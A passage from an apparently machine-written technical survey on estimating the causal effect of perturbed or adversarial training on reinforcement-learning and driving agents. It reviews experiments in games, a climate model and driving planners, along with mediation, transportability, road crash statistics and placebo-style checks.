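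Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $\delta_j$ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. In a game with 1,000 states, a draw of 0.1 would give a previously impossible move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Each such jump is rare, but there are hundreds of them. (A negative draw would give an impossible move a negative probability, so the program must correct for this in some way that the formula doesn't show.)

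Bono and colleagues then tested agents in the noisy game, comparing those trained in it (the treated arm) with those trained in the original game (the control arm). Each result is an average over 500 agents, so luck in training could hardly affect it. The control agents scored higher in many of the games, and this held for two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring.

The result also held for some changes more meaningful than random noise. In a version of Pac-Man where the ghosts could teleport, agents trained with ordinary ghosts did better than agents trained with teleporting ones.

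An agent that learned perfectly from the noisy game would have found the best possible policy for it, so no other agent could do better there. The effect must therefore come from imperfect learning. Noise makes the outcome of each action less predictable, so an agent needs more experience to work out which actions are good. These agents had 1,000 training episodes each.

To find out when ordinary training wins, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each kind of agent had tried. They defined the divergence between the two as

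$$D = P_L + P_G$$

where $P_L$ is the percentage of combinations that only the treated agents tried and $P_G$ is the percentage that only the control agents tried. In games where the treated agents won, the divergence was larger on average. Where both kinds of agent had explored nearly the same combinations, the control agents did as well or better. This makes sense if perturbed training has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is experience of situations that the ordinary game rarely produces, and the cost is a noisier lesson. If the noise doesn't lead to new situations, only the cost remains.

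The correlation between divergence and the gap in reward was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. These correlations are modest, and squaring them suggests that divergence accounts for about 18 and 7 percent of the variation in rank. Their positive sign is also puzzling. Bono and colleagues define the gap as the control agents' reward minus the treated agents', and the treated agents tended to win when divergence was large, so the correlations should be negative. They probably subtracted the other way round. Either way, the analysis can't establish that differences in exploration caused the differences in reward.

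Bono and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. They tested only Atari-style games, and most of their agents used classical algorithms that store a separate value for each combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. An appendix partly addresses the second limitation with tests of DQN agents on three Pac-Man layouts, using 50 agents per result and training each for 10,000 episodes. The results were consistent with the main findings.

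### A small climate-policy experiment

An older result is similar but based on much less data. In the master's thesis *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) trained agents to choose policies in a simple model of the climate and the economy. At each step, an agent could slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or do neither. Control agents trained with fixed model parameters. For treated agents, every parameter changed at random at the start of each episode, typically by about 3 percent.

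Wolf then tested all the agents in a single new version of the model, with parameters drawn in the same way. The table gives the average reward over three training seeds.

| Algorithm | Fixed parameters | Noisy parameters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358.5 | 380.3 | +21.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 322.1 | 153.9 | −168.2 |
| A2C | 423.8 | 332.8 | −91.0 |
| PPO | 404.9 | 271.4 | −133.5 |

Three of the four algorithms did better when trained without noise. But for dueling DQN and PPO, one bad seed out of three caused much of the loss, and their 95 percent intervals extend hundreds of points in both directions. Only A2C's interval, about −91 ± 52, excludes zero, and Wolf found A2C's high score in this test surprising and attributed it to chance.

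The test also changed the parameters by only 3 percent, which may be too little for training with noise to offer much benefit. There was only one test environment, so the result could depend on which one was drawn. Wolf suspects that poorly tuned settings also contributed to the failures, since the algorithms with fewer settings coped better with the noise. The experiment is an example of perturbed training going wrong, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

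### CriticalScenes: one method, two driving systems

The same training data can also affect different systems very differently. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) altered recorded driving scenes so that another vehicle threatened a collision, and calculated a path that would avoid it. They used these examples to adapt two existing driving planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, which turn camera images into a planned path. The planners learned by imitating the calculated paths, not by reinforcement learning, so the study is only indirectly relevant to reinforcement-learning agents.

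The researchers tested the planners in a separate photorealistic simulator, with 2,000 drives for each version. The table gives collision rates in percent.

| Planner | Head-on threats | Stationary obstacles | Threats from the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, adapted | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
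| SparseDrive, adapted | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

SparseDrive's overall collision rate fell by 24.5 percentage points, or 46 percent, while UniAD's fell by 1.5 points, or 2 percent. UniAD's change would be small enough to be due to chance even if all 2,000 drives were independent. UniAD hit fewer stationary obstacles, but this was partly offset by slightly more collisions of the other two kinds.

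Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the planners represent possible paths. SparseDrive starts from a list of 18 typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones before training. UniAD had no such list. Adding the paths without further training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0 percent, so the new paths alone didn't produce the gain. They may still have helped the planner learn from the new examples, but the researchers didn't test this.

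The size of SparseDrive's gain is uncertain. Its performance in simulated drives peaked after two of the five rounds of training and then declined, and the researchers report results from the peak. If they used the same test to identify the peak and to measure the gain, the 28.2 percent figure is probably too favourable. The control planners also had no extra training on ordinary scenes, while the adapted planners were trained on 100 ordinary and 100 altered scenes.

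SparseDrive also became less accurate at ordinary planning. On a standard set of recorded drives, the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the recorded car's position grew from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, while UniAD's hardly changed. UniAD had become much better at predicting safe paths in the altered scenes, but most of that improvement disappeared when it had to drive, with each decision affecting its next input.

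### What the sign of the effect seems to depend on

The choice of outcome measure most easily changes whether perturbed training appears to help or harm. In the RCG experiments, all five kinds of perturbed training reduced crashes compared with ordinary training, but GOOSE also reduced successful drives and CAT barely changed them.

The sign of the effect also seems to depend on whether the agent can learn something useful from the perturbation. A driving agent can brake for a car that cuts in, which it rarely gets to practice in ordinary traffic. An agent in a game can't prevent a random jump to another state, so it has less to learn from one. This would explain why many kinds of adversarial traffic helped while random noise often hurt, but the evidence is indirect because the games and the driving experiments differ in almost everything else. Adversarial traffic can also fail, as it did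 in GOOSE.

In the two studies that tried both fixed and adaptive CAT adversaries, the fixed ones helped much less. This is more direct evidence that adaptation matters.

Results also depend on the learner, as the two planners in *CriticalScenes* show, and may depend on how a team applies a method. Three teams compared SEAL with ordinary training. SEAL cut crashes by 7.7 points in the RCG experiments, which shared several researchers with the original SEAL project, and by 5 points in Kim and Choi's hard scenes. But when Liu and colleagues trained agents on fixed SEAL scenarios, collisions fell by 2 points in ordinary scenes and rose by 1 point in dangerous ones.

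## What the estimate shows about cause

Calling these differences effects implies that perturbed training caused them. Unusually, Rana and Malhi argue for this claim instead of assuming it. They describe their experiment as equivalent to a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which patients receive a drug. Most of their argument holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

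### The argument from control

The argument has four steps:

1. The experimenters control the whole process that generates the data.
2. They can therefore keep every training condition the same in both arms except the perturbation.
3. This leaves no *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both which training an agent gets and how well it later drives.
4. The difference between the arms' average scores is therefore the effect of the perturbation.

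Rana and Malhi express the conclusion as an equation, where $T$ is 1 for perturbed training and 0 for ordinary training:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0]$$

The left side is the average treatment effect. The right side is the expected difference between the scores that the two arms actually earn.

Researchers have very good but incomplete control over a simulator, because the seed doesn't fix everything. If a laboratory trains its control agents in March and its treated agents in June, after buying new machines, the two groups differ in hardware as well as traffic. Assigning runs to machines at random solves this problem.

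The two arms can have different experiences even when the researcher keeps their conditions the same. For example, treated agents may crash sooner and so drive fewer steps in 3,072 episodes. The perturbation causes this difference, so the difference is part of the total effect rather than confounding. If the researcher also changed the learning rate in only one arm, the estimate would combine the effects of both changes.

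The equivalence to a randomised trial depends on the training runs in the two arms being comparable before treatment begins. They are comparable on average when their seeds come from the same source and the researcher keeps every run. Rana and Malhi partly base the equivalence on their random test episodes, but these don't make the training runs comparable. Similarly, a doctor who measured one treated patient and one untreated patient 100 times each would not have run a randomised trial.

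The runs must also not affect each other. Runs in separate programs normally don't, but they do if treated and control agents share a store of driving experience, or if one adversary learns from attacking several agents at once.

With independent runs in both arms, the difference in means estimates a causal effect. In some ways the evidence is cleaner than a medical trial's, since no agent drops out or departs from its assigned training. But this is the effect of one change to the training code, for one algorithm, training budget and simulator. Rana and Malhi conclude more broadly that agents perform better after training with a wider range of collision-prone scenarios, but their experiment can't establish that for scenarios, algorithms and simulators they didn't try.

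### One name for many treatments

A potential outcome such as $Y(1)$ is a single number only if "perturbed training" means a single thing. The usual theory assumes *consistency*, which means that a treated unit's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss the example of surgery. If surgeons differ in skill, the potential outcome under "surgery" is ambiguous until someone names the surgeon, so they write $Y(1,k)$, where $k$ is the version of the treatment.

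Different versions of a treatment can also arise after it has begun. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting breastfeeding. Some mothers continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some supplement with other milk, so a baby's weight at three months depends on more than the decision to start.

"Risky training" can mean reckless braking, sudden cut-ins or denser traffic, in any amount. Even CAT training had fixed and adaptive versions, which may explain some of its conflicting results.

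VanderWeele and Hernan show that an ordinary randomised comparison is still valid when the versions differ. It estimates the average effect when each unit gets the version that the study would have given it. The answer therefore depends on the mix. Suppose mildly reckless traffic raises the number of collision-free episodes by 12 per 100, and severely reckless traffic lowers it by 4. A study that gives each version to half of its treated runs will find an average gain of 4. If only a fifth of the runs get the mild version, the result is

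$$0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times (-4) = -0.8$$

Both estimates are correct, though one suggests that perturbed training helps and the other that it harms. VanderWeele and Hernan add that some version of the control could be better than every version of the treatment, even if the treatment is better on average. An ordinary simulator with a better mix of roads might be such a version.

An adversary that targets each agent's weaknesses produces different attacks in every run. The effect of training with the adversary is still well defined, because every treated run uses the same rule for generating attacks, but the effect of any particular set of attacks is much harder to estimate. If agents that faced harsher attacks drive better, the attacks may have taught them more, or the adversary may have attacked better drivers harder. Skill affects both the attacks and the final score, so it confounds comparisons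 within the treated arm.

A researcher could separate the two by recording the attacks from some runs and replaying them to randomly chosen new agents. Comparing these agents with others that face a live adversary would also show how much the adversary's adaptation matters.

### Why did the agents improve?

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use a braking car to distinguish two kinds of causal question. The first, whether braking hard will avoid an accident, is about the effect of an action. The second, whether hard braking is the reason no accident happened, requires knowing how the same situation would have turned out without it.

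The second question is unusually easy to investigate in a simulator. The researcher can restore the moment before the agent braked, block the brake, and replay the scene with the same random numbers. Repeating this for many near misses would show how often braking prevented a collision. The average treatment effect can't show this because it is a *total effect*, which combines the effects of everything that perturbed training changed.

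At least three mechanisms could reduce collisions, and each makes a prediction that a researcher can test.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Better avoidance | Treated agents crash less even from the same position and speed | Start both kinds of agent from the same saved moments, just before a hazard |
| Slower driving | Control agents crash less when they drive as slowly | Limit the control agents' speed |
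| Wider exploration | Varied but harmless practice helps as much | Train another arm in ordinary traffic from unusual starting positions |

Perturbed training may affect performance through more than one mechanism. In the invented example below, control agents normally drive at 25 metres per second and treated agents at 20. The researcher tests each kind of agent at both speeds and counts collisions per 100 episodes.

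| | At 25 metres per second | At 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Control agents | 20 | 14 |
| Treated agents | 17 | 10 |

At their normal speeds, treated agents have 10 fewer collisions (10 against 20). *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a textbook by VanderWeele, lists the components into which such a total can be divided. Some of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, here speed, some bypasses it, and some comes from an interaction between the treatment and that variable. Changing only the training, at 25 metres per second, prevents 3 collisions. Changing only the speed, with control agents, prevents 6. The interaction accounts for the remaining one:

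$$(10 - 17) - (14 - 20) = -1$$

Slowing down helps treated agents slightly more than it helps control agents. In this example, a speed limit could give a manufacturer more than half of the benefit without retraining.

The researcher has to set the speeds rather than select episodes in which the control agents happened to drive slowly, because control agents probably slow down in heavy traffic, and their slow episodes would then be harder than average. Even a speed limit is an imperfect test, because an agent may drive badly at a speed it seldom used in training.

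Exploration is the hardest of the three to isolate. Bono and colleagues found that treated agents tended to win in games where the two arms had explored different situations, but this was only a correlation. A placebo arm would provide better evidence, as long as it visited as many new situations as the treated arm.

### Seeds and scenarios that get worse

Perturbed training can improve average performance while making many individual runs worse, as in the four-seed example, where it made two of the four agents worse. When the arms share seeds, the researcher can see in which pairs the perturbed agent did worse, but the harm to any one seed might disappear after a trivial change to the code, given how easily Kwok and colleagues sent a network to a different solution.

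A researcher could train each control seed twice, with a tiny change to the initial weights the second time, to see how much results vary without perturbed training. If the differences between these paired control runs vary as much across seeds as the differences between treated and control runs, there is no evidence that perturbed training works better for some seeds than others.

Differences between scenarios are often more useful, because a company can know in advance whether its cars will face roundabouts or motorways. But these differences can easily appear by chance. If perturbed training halves the collision rate in each of 200 scenarios, from 20 percent to 10 percent, and ten treated and ten control agents drive each scenario once, treated agents will still crash more often than control agents in about 33 of the 200 scenarios by chance.

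A list of scenarios where performance seemed to get worse is weak evidence of harm. Researchers get better evidence by choosing a few groups of scenarios before the test, such as intersections and open roads, and estimating the effect in each. If a group chosen afterwards looks worse, they can check the result with new test seeds and, ideally, new training runs.

### When an effect carries over

Most people who train driving agents want to know how the agents will perform outside the test simulator. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when an experimental result from one setting can be used to calculate the effect in another, which they call *transportability*. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers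 can average the age-specific effects, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

For driving agents, the age of the patient might become the type of traffic. A *selection diagram* shows which parts of the system differ between the settings:

$$\text{training} \longrightarrow \text{collision} \longleftarrow \text{traffic} \longleftarrow S$$

Arrows run from causes to effects, and $S$ marks a difference between the settings. Here $S$ points only to traffic, so the settings may have different amounts of each type. The missing arrow from $S$ to collision is an assumption that a given agent in a given type of traffic is equally likely to crash in either setting. If it holds, the formula for the new setting is

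$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The star marks the new setting, $y$ is the outcome, and $z$ is the type of traffic. The expression $do(x)$ means that the researcher sets the training condition to $x$. The first term on the right comes from the experiment, and the second is how common each type of traffic is in the new setting. The effect in the new setting is the difference between the formula's values for the two arms.

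The estimate uses the same arithmetic as weighting several test sets. The diagram shows the conditions under which the result is valid.

One mistake is to reweight by a proxy for the factor that changes the effect. If perturbed training helps mainly with impatient drivers, and the simulator's dense roads happen to be full of them, reweighting by density will give the wrong answer for a city whose dense roads are full of patient drivers. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with an example in which language skills are a proxy for age.

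Another mistake is to treat something the agent influences as a fixed feature of the setting. For example, the gap to the car in front may affect collisions, but perturbed training can teach an agent to leave longer gaps. The researcher then can't use the same distribution of gaps for both arms, and must instead use $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the distribution of gaps that each kind of agent would leave in the new setting.

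### From the simulator to the road

Moving from a simulator to a real road breaks the assumption that $S$ doesn't point to collision. Real brakes respond differently, cameras get dirty, and people may react to a robot car in ways that simulated drivers don't. The same agent in apparently the same traffic can therefore have a different chance of crashing, and counting how often each type of traffic occurs on the road won't correct for that. (The agents still train in the simulator, so only the test changes setting.)

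Measuring more variables can fix part of the problem. If tyre grip is the only important difference, the researcher can test both arms at many levels of grip, measure how common each level is on real roads, and reweight by grip as well as traffic. In the diagram, $S$ would then point to grip instead of collision. But this works only for differences that the researcher has thought of and measured. The simulator must also cover the conditions found on real roads, because a simulator without icy roads produces no estimate for ice that could be reweighted.

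Browne and Forney (2022), in *Exploiting Causal Structure for Transportability in Online, Multi-Agent Environments*, mention driving agents trained in simulation as an example of the transport problem. Their own agents choose between options such as online advertisements and watch other agents do the same in environments that may differ. They compare the environments one variable at a time to find the differences, then use only the data from other agents that should carry over. These agents learned the best choices faster than agents that ignored causal structure.

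The agents had the causal diagram from the start, and the simulations had no hidden confounders, so the method isn't ready to certify a car. The same idea could still help with driving. For example, a researcher could compare how often simulated and real drivers brake at a given gap and add an $S$ wherever the rates differ.

### What road statistics can't isolate

Real crash records avoid the problem of applying results from one setting to another, but they rarely compare two ways of training. For example, Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. An 82% reduction implies about 185 crashes, compared with 1,026 expected for human drivers.

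That is strong evidence about a deployed system, but the system includes sensors, maps, software and a choice of where to drive. Because the control is a human driver rather than the same car with ordinary training, the comparison can't show how much of the 82 percent, if any, came from perturbed training.

The average also covers large differences between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The overall figure would be a poor forecast for a new city that resembles San Francisco.

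To isolate a training change on the road, a company would have to install two versions of its software, identical except for the training, in randomly chosen cars. This would take an enormous amount of driving. In the institute's data, Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles. If crashes are independent, an 80 percent chance of detecting a further 10 percent reduction requires

$$(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{1.28 + 1.152}{0.128^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

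million miles with each version. Detecting a 30 percent reduction would still take about 116 million miles with each.

### A different average treatment effect

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, also estimate an average treatment effect, but their treatment is the disturbance rather than the training. Their agents play simple games while their observations sometimes go black, freeze, or contain random or adversarial noise. The formula averages how much interference changes the agent's predicted return over the steps of an episode, so the units are moments in a game rather than training runs. A large effect means that interference changes the predicted return substantially, but it doesn't show that training has made the agent robust.

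The researchers also propose a new agent, CIQ, which learns to recognise disturbed observations from labels it receives during training. Comparing CIQ trained with and without these labels comes closer to measuring a training effect. On a pole-balancing task with 20 percent interference, CIQ scored 195.1 when trained with the labels and 135.1 when trained without them, so the labels added about 60 points.

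Yang and colleagues then apply three refutation tests, which look for signs that a causal estimate is wrong:

- **Random common cause.** They add an invented random variable as a possible confounder. The estimate should hardly change.
- **Placebo treatment.** They replace the real treatment with random values. The estimate should fall to about zero.
- **Random subset.** They remove some of the data at random. The estimate should stay about the same.

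The table gives their results when 10 percent of the interference labels are wrong.

| Interference | Original estimate | Random common cause | Placebo treatment | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.029 | 0.249 |
| Black-out | 0.235 | 0.221 | 0.024 | 0.235 |
| Random noise | 0.179 | 0.176 | 0.012 | 0.175 |
| Frozen screen | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.017 | 0.144 |

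These results are mostly as they should be, although the placebo estimates, which should be near zero, are still 7 to 12 percent of the originals. The tests look less reassuring when 20 percent of the labels are wrong. The original estimates then fall to between 0.059 and 0.087, and removing a random subset of the data lowers the estimate for frozen screens by a third.

Passing all three tests is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The estimate from the laboratory that trained its treated agents on new machines would pass them all, even though it mixes the effect of the hardware with the effect of the training. Adding an invented random variable would hardly change the estimate, because the variable has nothing to do with the machines. Random treatment labels would give an effect near zero, and random subsets would give much the same answer as the full data.

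### Checks for a training comparison

Researchers who control the training can run stronger checks, because they can create new data instead of only rearranging what they have.

The most useful check is probably to compare control agents with other control agents. The researcher trains a second control arm, labels it "treated", and runs the entire analysis on it. The estimated effect should be close to zero. This check would have exposed the sign error in Rana and Malhi's printed formula, which gives a large positive effect even for identical agents. It can also detect the hardware problem, but only if the mislabeled arm is trained on the same machines and schedule as the real treated arm.

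The researcher should judge the result by its confidence interval, because the averages of two identical arms will almost always differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing averages alone, with five runs each, gave false positives more than half the time. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the arms are equal, and *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* describes such effects only as "not detected". Given the spread in the ten-run table, a fault that changed the average by 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

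A zero-dose check can be more sensitive. The researcher runs the perturbed simulator's code with the perturbation size set to zero, using the same seeds as the control arm. If the software is fully reproducible and the extra code doesn't shift the random numbers, every score should match exactly. Any mismatch then means the perturbed simulator differs from the ordinary one in some way besides the intended perturbation.

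Shuffling the labels of the finished runs is the direct counterpart of the placebo test. With five runs per arm, there are 252 ways to choose which five count as treated. If many of those choices give a difference at least as large as the real labels do, the result could easily be luck.

A researcher with few runs can leave out one run at a time instead of removing a random subset. In the ten-run table, the estimated effect of 5 points falls to 2.75 without the best treated run and rises to 7.25 without the best control run.
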